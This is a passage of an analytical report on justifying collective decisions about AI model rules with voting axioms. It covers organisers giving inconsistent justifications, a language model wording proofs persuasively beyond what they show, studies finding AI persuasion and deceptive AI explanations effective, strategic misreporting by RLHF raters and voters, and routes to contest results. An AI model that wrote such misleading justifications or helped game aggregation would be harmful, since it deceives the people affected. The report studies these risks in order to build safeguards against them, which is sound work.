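Suppose a group's standard permits only two decisions, using f1 on profile 1 and using f4 on profile 2. The outcome must then be a on profile 1 and b on profile 2. Only f2 produces both outcomes, so the group adopts f2. But the standard permits no decision made by f2, so the group now violates its own standard every time.

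The paradox can arise only when a standard combines requirements on the rule with requirements on the profile and outcome, for example by requiring both a fair procedure and a fair result.

It can also affect Voting by Axioms, the method in which a group ranks sets of axioms and uses the highest-ranked set that forces an outcome. In another example from Abramowitz and Mattei, there are two profiles, three alternatives and two axioms, with P ranked above Q:

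| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom P allows | a | a or b |
| Axiom Q allows | b or c | c |
| The method elects | a | c |

Axiom P forces outcome a on profile 1 but does not force an outcome on profile 2, so the group turns to axiom Q, which forces c there. The resulting rule satisfies neither axiom, because P forbids c on profile 2 and Q forbids a on profile 1.

Abramowitz and Mattei present this as a counterexample to a claim by Schmidtlein and Endriss. The claim was that if an axiom restricts each profile separately, as P and Q do, and it forces outcomes, then both the outcomes and the procedure will be consistent with it. The theorem behind the claim still holds, because it covers only the profiles on which the axiom helps to decide. The example refutes the stronger idea that an axiom used for some decisions governs all of them.

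Organisers could easily give participants that stronger impression. If a group ranks the Condorcet principle above the Borda axioms, as in the version that reproduces Black's rule, the Borda axioms determine the outcome for the seven ballots above. The organisers can truthfully say that these axioms force the choice of a, but not that their method satisfies reinforcement, because no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner does.

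### A different reason for everyone

Software can also tailor a justification to each participant. Suppose the two stakeholders in the original minority had ranked b over a over c. Policy a would then be the Condorcet winner and also lead b by 8 to 7 in Borda points. The organisers could tell a stakeholder who believes in majority rule that the Condorcet principle was decisive, and tell another who prefers the Borda axioms that those axioms were.

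Both accounts are true if the organisers mean that each set of axioms forces outcome a on these ballots. But if they mean that their rule satisfies each set, at least one account is false, because the Borda axioms and the Condorcet principle are incompatible. Personalised accounts of an outcome can all be true as long as each is a valid justification, whereas personalised accounts of a rule can all be true only if the rule used satisfies every principle they mention.

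Abramowitz and Mattei give a similar case based on their four-rule example. The organisers tell one person that the decision obeyed the group's standard and tell another that they used f2. The two statements cannot both be true, because the standard never permits f2. If the two people see only the profile and the outcome, neither can detect the problem. Abramowitz and Mattei suggest that people might detect it by auditing the rule, by seeing the explanations given to others, or by receiving a series of explanations that have to be consistent across several decisions.

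Comparing explanations is probably the easiest of these, and Le Merrer and Trédan likewise suggest that users pool their observations. But participants would have to recognise the contradiction. "The Condorcet principle was decisive" and "reinforcement was decisive" do not sound incompatible to anyone who has not heard of Young and Levenglick's theorem. Formal statements help because once participants have put the axioms together, a program can test whether any rule satisfies them all. Checking each proof separately would not reveal the contradiction.

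Organisers may be able to claim for quite a while that they follow two conflicting principles before a decision reveals the conflict. For three voters and three alternatives, the Borda rule departs from the Condorcet principle in only 18 of 204 profiles. If these profiles were equally likely, the two would agree in all of ten successive elections about 40% of the time. Real preferences are not random, so this is only a rough indication.

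They also have a motive to do so. Abramowitz and Mattei consider three participants in the four-rule example. One accepts a on profile 1 or b on profile 2, whatever the rule. Another accepts only rule f1, and the third accepts only rule f4. The table shows how many of the three would accept the decision.

| What the organisers do | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elect a, then b, and claim to have used f1, then f4 | 2 | 2 |
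| Elect a, then b, and say truthfully that the rule is f2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always use f1 and say so | 2 | 1 |

The dishonest approach wins the most acceptance. It is deceptive because f1 would elect a on profile 2, whereas the organisers would elect b. An experiment that measured only acceptance would favour this approach, which is another reason to ask whether participants' acceptance is warranted.

### Persuasive wording

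Most participants would need somebody to translate a formal proof into ordinary language, and organisers may well give this job to a language model. The proof for policy b shows that every rule satisfying six axioms elects b on the chatbot profile. The model might call b "the only fair outcome", or describe the six imaginary votes as "perfectly balanced" without mentioning that they reverse the majority between a and b. The proof would still be correct, but readers would believe more than it establishes.

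Research on political persuasion suggests that such a text could be effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about British policy questions. Elite competitive debaters, who had spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, shifted people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. The AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

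Much of this advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up".

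The claim that AI-written justifications would have similar effects is an inference, because the participants in these experiments had not recently lost a vote, and the models were trying to change their views on policy, not to explain a proof. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that people who have put effort into a consultation may be harder to persuade. The AI models' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later. But a temporary effect may be enough for the organisers if participants have only a few weeks to object.

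*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations more directly, using the much older GPT-3. The 1,192 participants rated whether statements were true, saw an AI verdict with or without a reason, and could then revise their ratings. For false news headlines, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected.

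Deceptive explanations of false headlines persuaded participants less when the stated reason did not imply the verdict. If this carries over to collective decisions, it should help people reject a proof with an obvious gap. It would not help them reject a selective justification of b, because that argument is logically valid.

Line-by-line checking is more useful against persuasive wording than against the other kinds of deception, because readers can compare the text with the proof. They would find nothing in the proof to support the phrase "the only fair outcome", for example. But they have to make the comparison themselves, and a language model can add more claims than most people have the patience to check. Software can verify the formal steps, but deciding whether "perfectly balanced" fairly describes six imaginary votes takes judgment. Organisers could reduce the risk by using a fixed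 sentence for each type of axiom instance instead of letting a model write freely. The results for the restricted model suggest that shorter text might also help.

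## How participants can game the aggregation

Participants may misreport their preferences to get a better outcome, so a result can rest on false ballots even when the organisers describe the voting rule honestly and publish a valid proof. Under the Borda rule, the three chatbot stakeholders who rank a over b over c see a lose to b by one point. Each can take a point from b by ranking it last.

| Supporters of a who report a over c over b | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
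|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| One | 6 | 6 | 3 | a and b tie |
| Two | 6 | 5 | 4 | a |
| Three | 6 | 4 | 5 | a |

With two false ballots, a is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, so the seven axioms can justify only a. Honest ballots would have given supporters of b an argument for b. The justification of a still has no formal flaw, because it shows only what the axioms require if the reported rankings are true.

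The tactic can also backfire. If all three supporters of a bury b this way, the other two stakeholders can respond by ranking c over b over a. Policy c, under which the chatbot declines to answer disputed questions, then wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 2 for b. All five stakeholders actually prefer b to c, but the Pareto principle rules b out because all five ballots rank c above it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

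Changing the rule does not remove the problem. In the earlier seven-voter example, plurality elects a, which has three first places. Two voters rank c over b over a. If those two put b first instead, b wins by 4 to 3, and they prefer b to a.

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get an outcome she prefers by misreporting, whatever the other ballots are. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides, if it meets three conditions:

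- It always elects exactly one alternative, without using chance.
- It accepts every possible ranking from every voter.
- At least three alternatives can win, each on some profile.

Each condition suggests a way to prevent manipulation. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the alternative the voter likes less. If the organisers allow chance, they can draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. This method, called random dictatorship, gives nobody a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only when it is drawn. On the chatbot profile, it would elect a with probability 60% and b with 40%.

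The organisers can also rely on preferences being single-peaked, as they are in the chatbot profile. They could line up the five favourites (a, a, a, b, b) and elect the middle one, a. A voter whose favourite lies to one side of the middle can move the result only by claiming a favourite on the other side, which takes the result further from what she wants. This works only if everyone's real preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

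### Raters who misreport

Reward models aggregate comparisons in a way that resembles the Borda rule, so they have similar weaknesses. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two features of an answer, here called detail and warmth. One rater values only detail and the other only warmth. The first answer scores 1/2 on both features, and the second scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. Total satisfaction is 1 with the first answer and 3/4 with the second, so training should favour the first.

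Now suppose the rater who values detail pretends to dislike warmth just as strongly. The apparent total for the first answer falls to 1/2, so training favours the second answer. Her satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the other rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make a method that maximises total satisfaction almost worthless. But a strategyproof method can be nearly as bad, because with k raters it guarantees at most 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. Their proof treats the AI system's possible behaviours as alternatives in an election. By a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed behaviours, and either approach can be terrible for almost everyone.

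They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward function to each rater and takes the median of the raters' weights for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Exaggeration affects a median less than an average. If three raters give warmth weights of 1, 2 and 6, and the third claims 60 instead, the average rises from 3 to 21 but the median stays at 2.

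The guarantee assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. It also needs a lot of data, because one term in the bound on lost satisfaction is k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. With 1,000 raters and 15 features, each rater would have to make about 15 million comparisons to bring this term down to 1, ignoring constants. The real loss may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that for a consultation of ordinary size.

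A rater can also gain influence without choosing an answer she likes less. Someone who slightly prefers one answer might choose it 60% of the time, and she gains influence by choosing it every time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that in their model of standard RLHF, more exaggeration always helps. The incentive disappears only when every rater always chooses the answer she prefers. On average, the trained model then behaves as if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed her choice. This result depends on the trained model keeping that randomness. If further training concentrates its output on the highest-scoring answer, raters again have a reason to choose answers they like less over a strong rival to their favorite.

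Wojtowicz and colleagues also calculated how much total satisfaction random dictatorship loses on four sets of real choices. The table shows this loss as a share of the highest achievable total, measured against a model that chooses at random. The last column shows the average gap between the majority and the minority, where 1 means unanimity.

| Choices about | Satisfaction lost | Average majority margin |
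|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses are substantial, but far from the worst case, even though the chatbot data came from 2,387 people. The loss has no upper limit in theory. It becomes extreme when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite.

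Payments are another remedy. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as several hospitals, that share one fine-tuned model. If training maximises the groups' total satisfaction and nobody pays, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group the amount by which its participation lowers the others' total satisfaction. In the example with detail and warmth, the honest rater pays nothing, because the other rater's favourite answer wins anyway. If she lies, she gains 1/4 but owes 1/2.

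In tests with Llama-2 7B, an older open model, these charges made honesty the best strategy; without them, participants gained by exaggerating. Calculating the charges exactly requires one additional training run per group, though Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation. Companies that share a model might accept such a scheme, but a public consultation could hardly charge people for having unusual views. Its organisers could instead pay people for honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that reward truthful answers to subjective questions. Someone who cares enough about the result could still lie and forgo the reward.

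Filtering out suspicious raters does not easily solve the problem either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That study concerns unreliable answers, not strategic ones, but it shows how much a subset of raters can affect the result. This filter would also keep a rater who exaggerates by always choosing the same side, because her answers would look unusually consistent.

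### Near-copies of an option

Participants who can propose options may be able to change the result without misreporting their preferences. Suppose stakeholders are choosing only between a and b, and a leads by 3 to 2. A supporter of b then proposes a clumsier version of b, which everyone ranks just below b itself. The five ballots now have the same form as the original chatbot profile, with the clumsier version in place of c, so the Borda rule elects b by 7 points to 6.

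Near-copies can also arise by accident in AI training, because language models often generate the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the developers include four versions of policy a, and raters split evenly when they compare two of them. Each version of a then wins 54% of its comparisons on average, while b wins 52%, so a overtakes b even though no rater has changed her mind.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and co-workers that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. Four near-copies then share roughly the weight of one answer, and b stays ahead. The guarantee requires raters to be almost evenly split between near-copies, so it does not cover the clumsy version that everyone ranks below b. It also depends on how the developers measure similarity. Maximal lotteries, the probabilistic method described earlier, ignore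 exact copies, but even very close approximate copies can change their result.

### Coordinated voting

On Polis, participants write many of the statements themselves, so they could submit the same idea in many forms. Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public?* that moderators may reword or remove statements that repeat existing ideas. This limits flooding but gives moderators considerable power. The stakes can be high. In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber that Moats and Tseng studied, 1,737 participants cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements, and the government later revised several regulations.

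Coordinated voters may be harder to stop than repeated statements. To select statements for its public constitution, Anthropic multiplied each statement's support in two opinion groups, and the lowest selected score was 0.723. Suppose 95% of the larger group supports a statement, as do 43 of the 50 people in the smaller group who voted on it, giving a score of 0.82. Seven more "disagree" votes in the smaller group would lower the score to 0.72, just below the cut-off. The seven would have to vote like that group on other statements, or the clustering might place them in the larger group. Anthropic recruited its participants, which makes such infiltration difficult, but an open website doesn't have that protection.

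There seems to be no clear evidence that a campaign has changed a Polis result. Moats and Tseng do describe a case on Facebook, where a Danish municipality was consulting the public about its schools. Unionised teachers "bombed" the page with messages that questioned the authority of the process. The researchers running the exercise mapped the discussion by hashtags, which made the protest look like one concern among many. The teachers had coordinated, but they presumably meant what they wrote, so discounting their messages as manipulation would also have been a mistake.

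Fake participants are a clearer problem, and language models make them cheaper to run. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes voting rules by Shahaf and co-workers that protect the status quo by requiring a supermajority for change. If 10% of voters are fake, a threshold of 55% ensures that no change passes without the support of at least half the genuine voters. If a third are fake, the same guarantee requires a threshold of two-thirds, so a change needs as many votes as there are genuine voters. If more than a third are fake, the genuine voters can't pass a change without fake votes. The supermajority also has a political drawback, because it favours whatever text the developer started with.

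### Computational hardness as a defence

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed a different kind of protection, in which a profitable false ballot may exist but take too much computation to find. They showed that finding one is NP-hard for one variant of Copeland's rule, and later researchers found the same for several other rules.

The Borda rule has no such protection against a single voter. She can manipulate it by putting her favourite first and filling each remaining place with any alternative that would not overtake her favourite there. Suppose a chatbot stakeholder wants a to win and puts it first. Placing b second would give b 7 points against 6 for a, so she places c second, where it reaches only 3 points, and b last. This is the false ballot from the table. Working out how two voters should coordinate is NP-hard under the Borda rule, but only when the number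 of alternatives can grow. With three policies, two voters have only 36 combinations of ballots and can try them all.

As with finding justifications, NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. A manipulator may face an easy case, and she can use a method that often works because she does not need a guarantee. Her ignorance of the other ballots is probably a better safeguard than the difficulty of the calculation, but explanations can remove that ignorance.

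### What explanations disclose

The earlier contrastive explanation of b's victory mentioned that a and b would tie if one supporter of a swapped b and c. Participants can also use this to manipulate the vote. Supporters of a can falsely rank b below c, and the published totals show that two such ballots would be enough for a to win outright. The information comes too late for that vote, but it could help in later ones, since developers revise their constitutions and consult people repeatedly. If a group takes straw polls before deciding, as Boixel and Endriss suggest, participants would have the information in time.

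An and Du warn that annotators act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule. Keeping the rule secret would not stop every tactic. Raters in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model gain by exaggerating no matter what the others report, and groups in Sun and colleagues' experiments likewise gain by overstating their size. Burying a rival depends more on disclosure, because the voter has to know which rival to bury.

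It is unclear whether anyone has measured how much manipulation explanations cause. The user studies described earlier measured satisfaction, acceptance, trust and understanding, not whether people would vote differently next time. In one of them, the restaurant study by Waterschoot and colleagues, participants correctly answered only about half the questions about what would change a recommendation, with or without an explanation. Most people may therefore learn little about strategy from short explanations. An organised group with a computer, or a chatbot to advise it, would probably learn more from the full ballots.

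Published ballots can also expose individuals. Participants in Anthropic's consultation cast about 38 votes each, and even 30 votes with three possible answers allow about 200 trillion combinations, so nearly every voting record is probably unique. Somebody who knows how a colleague voted on a few distinctive statements might be able to find her record, even with names removed, and read the rest. Detailed rankings also make it easier to buy votes. With ten alternatives, a buyer can tell a voter what to put first, prescribe one of 362,880 orders for the other nine, and then look for that ranking in the published ballots.

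Keeping the ballots secret removes these risks, but it also prevents participants from checking the count or the premises of a justification. The organisers could then deceive participants in the ways described in the previous section with much less risk of discovery. Withholding the rule as well would be worse, since participants could not tell which axioms it satisfies.

A partial solution is to publish only the head-to-head totals, such as 5 to 0 for b over c. Anyone can use them to find the Condorcet winner and recalculate the Borda scores, since an alternative's score is the sum of its votes against the others. But participants would need an auditor to confirm that the totals match the ballots, and a would-be manipulator can still see that b won by one point. The totals do not fully protect privacy either, because 5 to 0 reveals that all five people ranked b above c.

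The timing of disclosure may matter more than the amount. Organisers can publish the aggregation rule before the vote, so that they cannot choose it to suit the result. They can also keep the ballots and running totals sealed until voting closes. If they recruit new participants for each consultation, most of the people who learn how close one vote was will not vote in the next.

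## How a losing group could challenge the result

Participants who suspect that the organisers lost a ballot, or who reject an axiom behind the result, need a way to challenge the result. Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision on stated grounds and have it reconsidered. Researchers disagree about how much contestability should cover.

### Narrow and broad definitions

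The narrow definitions of contestability concern one decision about one person. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define it as giving the person enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. They distinguish it from recourse, which helps her get a better decision next time, and from what they call justification, in which developers defend a whole system by showing that it is reliable. To contest a decision, the person affected has to find the error in her own case.

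Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards and deliberately leave out challenges to the standards themselves. For example, a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should reverse a refusal if it was based on the wrong income figure.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues take a broader view. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes a definition of contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", which includes their design. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes a related ideal, the "Agonistic Arena", in which conflict is productive. Most people seem to understand contestability more narrowly. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI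 ethics and found that a majority thought of it as an appeal after the decision.

A group that loses a public consultation needs the broad definition, because the organisers chose the participants and the options before anyone voted. But an objection based on the organisers' own standards is harder for them to dismiss.

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) write in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a challenge requires an explanation from the system, grounds from the challenger, a way for the two to interact, and the ability to correct whatever the challenge exposes. They also distinguish three targets for a challenge. The chatbot stakeholders could object to outcome b, to a step in the reasoning that led to it, or to the voting rule in general. They could object to the outcome without an explanation from the system, but would need one to dispute its reasoning.

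Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision is contestable if equally well-supported models give conflicting predictions about the person. This argument does not carry over to voting. Equally reasonable voting rules also give conflicting results, but if that were enough to overturn b, it would be enough to overturn a as well, and no outcome could stand. The chatbot profile also has no hidden correct winner that a voting rule could miss, unlike a loan prediction, which can be wrong about whether somebody will repay.

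### Six grounds for a challenge

The grounds below follow the order of the process.

| Ground | What would settle it | Does an axiom-based justification help? |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong people took part | Recruitment records, compared with the people the system affects | No, it takes the voters as given |
| The list of options was unfair | Records of who added, reworded or removed each option, and a recount without the disputed one | Slightly, if it still works after the list changes |
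| The ballots are inaccurate | Participants' checks of their own ballots, and the original wording of merged statements | No, it takes the ballots as given |
| The organisers did not apply the stated rule | A recount, and tests on other ballots | Partly, because it can expose a wrong winner |
| The axioms are unacceptable | Argument about their consequences, since no record can settle it | Yes, it shows which axioms the result needs |
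| The model does not follow the result | Tests of the model's behaviour | No |

A fault early in the process can make the later questions irrelevant. Suppose the organisers failed to invite two stakeholders who rank c over b over a. With their ballots included, b beats a by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 2. It also wins under the Borda rule, with 9 points to 6 each for a and c, so the Condorcet principle and the Borda axioms would agree on b. In the consultation for Claude's public constitution, the participants were all American adults familiar with generative AI, so a user in another country could object that she uses the model too. Recruitment records can show that such users were missing, but they can't settle whether those users should have been included.

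The list of options matters just as much. Nobody ranks policy c first, but if it were removed, a would win under both the Borda rule and the Condorcet principle. The supporters of a could ask who proposed c and whether that person already knew how the others would vote. In a consultation where participants write the statements, a losing group would need a record of what moderators removed. In Anthropic's consultation, they removed about three quarters of the submissions.

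A single wrong ballot can also change the result. If one of the two ballots for b originally ranked b first, a second and c third, and a clerk swapped a and c, the correct count is a tie at 7 points. Huang and Grote consider counterfactual explanations an inefficient way to find errors in data. Likewise, knowing that one swap would change the result does not show that a clerk made it. Each participant can find such an error by looking up her own ballot.

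Organisations sometimes withhold the records that people need to challenge a result. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) argues that people need enough information to "meaningfully challenge" a decision, and cites a court case about EVAAS, a system for rating teachers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that teachers in Houston could not at first examine EVAAS because its workings were proprietary.

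If the organisers announced a voting rule, a recount is the simplest way to check the winner. A justification is more useful if they promised only to respect certain axioms. A proof that those axioms require b to win would show that the organisers broke their promise by declaring a. If they declared b, neither the proof nor a recount shows how they arrived at it.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals on a system a limited number of times. Participants in an election could similarly enter imaginary ballots after the vote and see who would win. In the earlier case where organisers used Black's rule but called it the Borda rule, one query could expose them. A participant who removed the two newcomers' ballots would see candidate a win, whereas the Borda rule would elect candidate b. However, dishonest organisers could connect the query page to a different rule,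 so an auditor would have to confirm that the page and the real count used the same program.

A losing group could use the same allowance of queries to investigate the last ground, putting its own test questions to the trained chatbot instead of relying on the developer's. For example, if the organisers adopted b, a proof that b should win would not show whether the chatbot follows it. The group could ask about twenty disputed topics and count how often the chatbot describes the main positions without choosing one.

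### A challenge to policy b

Suppose the organisers adopt b and give the six-axiom justification to the three supporters of a. The supporters check the ballots and the proof and find no mistake, so to challenge the result they have to reject an axiom.

Rejecting any one of anonymity, the Pareto principle or faithfulness would not help the losing group, because the other five axioms still force b. (The Pareto principle can replace faithfulness here, since it already gives a lone voter her favourite.) Rejecting neutrality would be hard to defend, since few people would want a policy's name to affect its chances. The remaining options are cancellation and reinforcement. The group rejects reinforcement, without which nothing in the organisers' corpus justifies b, and presents its own one-step justification of a from the Condorcet principle.

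The organisers defend reinforcement by arguing that the imaginary votes favour no policy overall. Supporters of policy a reply that most of those votes rank policy b above policy a.

Both sides now agree on the ballots, the arithmetic and what each axiom implies, but they still have no decision. They disagree only about whether a tied group should be able to change the winner when it joins a larger one.

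By the standard of Freiesleben and colleagues, the strength of the challenge depends on what the organisers endorsed beforehand. If they published only the six axioms, b is correct by their own standard, and the challengers are asking them to adopt a different standard. If their corpus also included the Condorcet principle, the challengers can appeal to that principle. Organisers who endorse all seven axioms should therefore say which one they would drop if the axioms conflict.

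### Settling a dispute about principles

The group could have ranked the axioms in advance, as in Voting by Axioms. An earlier system by Henin and Le Métayer lets people contest decisions by appealing to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues criticise it because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of the arguments' strength. Voting meets the first requirement unusually easily, since its axioms are already precise, but the group still has to rank them before anyone knows which policy the ranking favours. Abramowitz and Mattei show that committing to axioms that determine every outcome amounts to committing to a rule. Ranking the axioms therefore settles no more than choosing a rule would, although it does record the reasons for the choice.

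If nobody ranked the axioms in advance, the group could vote on them now. The common voting rules would all give the same result, because there are only two principles to choose between. But stakeholders who know which principle helps which policy would probably vote accordingly. The Condorcet principle would then win by 3 to 2, repeating the vote on the policies with c removed.

With three principles, the original problem returns. Suppose the third principle is that only first-place rankings count. Three stakeholders rank the Condorcet principle first, the Borda axioms second and the first-place principle third. The other two rank the Borda axioms first, the first-place principle second and the Condorcet principle third. These ballots have the same form as the chatbot profile, so the Condorcet principle selects itself and the Borda rule selects the Borda axioms. The group would need a further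 vote on how to count this one, and so on. Du notes that Berker and co-workers have begun to formalise how a group can select one rule from several, but somebody has to accept that selection procedure too. In practice, the regress stops at a procedure that people accepted before they knew its result.

The stakeholders could avoid the choice by deliberating. They might think of a fourth policy, such as having the chatbot describe the main positions and then say which one the evidence favours. Both camps might prefer this to losing. But they might also talk for weeks without agreeing on anything, so the organisers would still need a default.

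The remaining option is an appeal body. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" that includes an impartial reconsideration on a defined timetable and a remedy. It draws on Tom Tyler's account of procedural justice, in which people accept decisions if they had a voice, were treated neutrally and with respect, and were given reasons they could understand.

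An appeal body could investigate most of the six grounds, since they depend largely on records and tests, but ruling on the axioms would also require the authority to choose an aggregation rule. Du distinguishes this authority from the ability to apply a rule, and a panel that can check both proofs has only the ability. The most workable arrangement is probably for the panel to enforce the rule and corpus that the organisers announced before the vote, and to refer objections to the axioms to the next consultation, where participants can debate reinforcement without knowing whom it will help. The drawback is that the three supporters of a have to accept b in the meantime, even if their objection is a good one.

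### Safeguards

Most of the safeguards that would make a challenge realistic exist only as proposals.

| Safeguard | What AI companies have done |
|---|---|
| Publish the ballots | Anthropic's partners and staff published anonymised votes and code, and OpenAI published participants' rankings |
| Publish tests of the model's behaviour | OpenAI released test scenarios for its Model Spec |
| Give everybody the same account | Both companies published a general account of their consultation, without a justification from axioms |
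| Fix the rule and corpus before the vote | Apparently only proposed |
| Publish justifications of rival outcomes | Apparently only proposed |
| Have outsiders check the proof | Apparently only proposed, since there are no proofs to check |
| Let participants appeal | Apparently only proposed |

Fixing the rule and the corpus in advance gives less protection if the company can predict the votes. With a small private survey, the company would have learned that the Borda rule favours b, and it could then have announced that rule in advance. Letting the participants or an outside body choose the rule would be safer, provided they have not seen the survey results.

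To publish rival justifications, the organisers would run the program on all seven possible outcomes and release whatever it found. With the seven axioms used here, they would have to publish an argument for *a* beside the one for *b*, and explain why they preferred the argument for *b*. If the program finds no justification for an outcome, they should report only that it found none, because its search is limited.

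An independent reviewer can check a finished proof one step at a time. She should also compare the ballots in the proof with the published ones, since a valid proof about the wrong ballots does not justify the result. Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues include outside auditors among the people who need explanations, and point out that explanations can help verify that organisers applied their rules consistently across cases.

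A single public account makes it harder for organisers to give different people contradictory reasons. It also lets participants combine their objections, for example when one person notices a wrong ballot and another a weak axiom. Organisers can still offer a short version and translations, as long as every version cites the same rule and axioms.

### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, mainly when an automated decision concerns them individually. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on her. If a contract or her consent permits such a decision, she can contest it, ask for human intervention and give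 her point of view.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice clarified what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Trade secrets do not justify withholding the whole explanation.

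If the same standard applied to consultations, many axiom-based justifications would probably fail it. If the organisers construct an argument afterwards from axioms they never used, it does not describe the principles they applied. A long proof with imaginary votes would also be hard to call concise.

But the GDPR does not seem to cover decisions about a model's general rules. By adopting policy b, the organisers decide how the chatbot treats everyone, rather than using one person's data to decide something about her. Article 15 may still help with inaccurate ballots. The Court confirmed that people can check whether the personal data held about them are correct, and a ballot probably counts as personal data as long as the organisers can link it to the voter.

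Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation makes the decision using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, apart from one category. The decision must also significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

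A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some parts of the Act. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was not postponed, so the right to an explanation appears to be formally in force already. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

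Article 86 would not help the chatbot stakeholders even after that date, because it too covers decisions about individuals. Under another part of the Act, as set out in the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include a typical chatbot from a large AI company. The Office can act on a complaint and order the provider to explain its system. But it enforces only the obligations in the Act, and choosing the Borda axioms over the Condorcet principle does not violate any of them. For now, a group that objects to a model's general rules mostly depends on whatever procedure the developer offers.

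### Whether justification replaces influence

Critics can object that a developer with a good proof has less reason to let anyone change the result. The developer can answer every complaint by sending the proof again, while the losing group has no more power than before.

Pi and colleagues' evidence suggests this danger is real. They studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems, and found that institutions responded in six ways, one of which was to justify the algorithm. Arkansas officials called an algorithm that cut many disabled people's home care "much more objective" than human assessors, and abandoned it only after lawsuits and a public outcry. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called the 2020 A-level grades "robust" and "dependable" before students forced the withdrawal of the algorithm that produced them. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented public disputes,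 so the study does not show how common such defences are. None of the defences they quote was a proof from axioms, but a proof could serve the same purpose and would be harder for most people to answer.

They advise challengers to frame their case around procedural rights, not solely as a technical dispute. In Idaho, the state claimed that its formula for allocating disability benefits was a trade secret. The claimants argued that they had been given no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. The chatbot stakeholders could similarly argue that nobody told them the rule before they voted, without taking a position on reinforcement.

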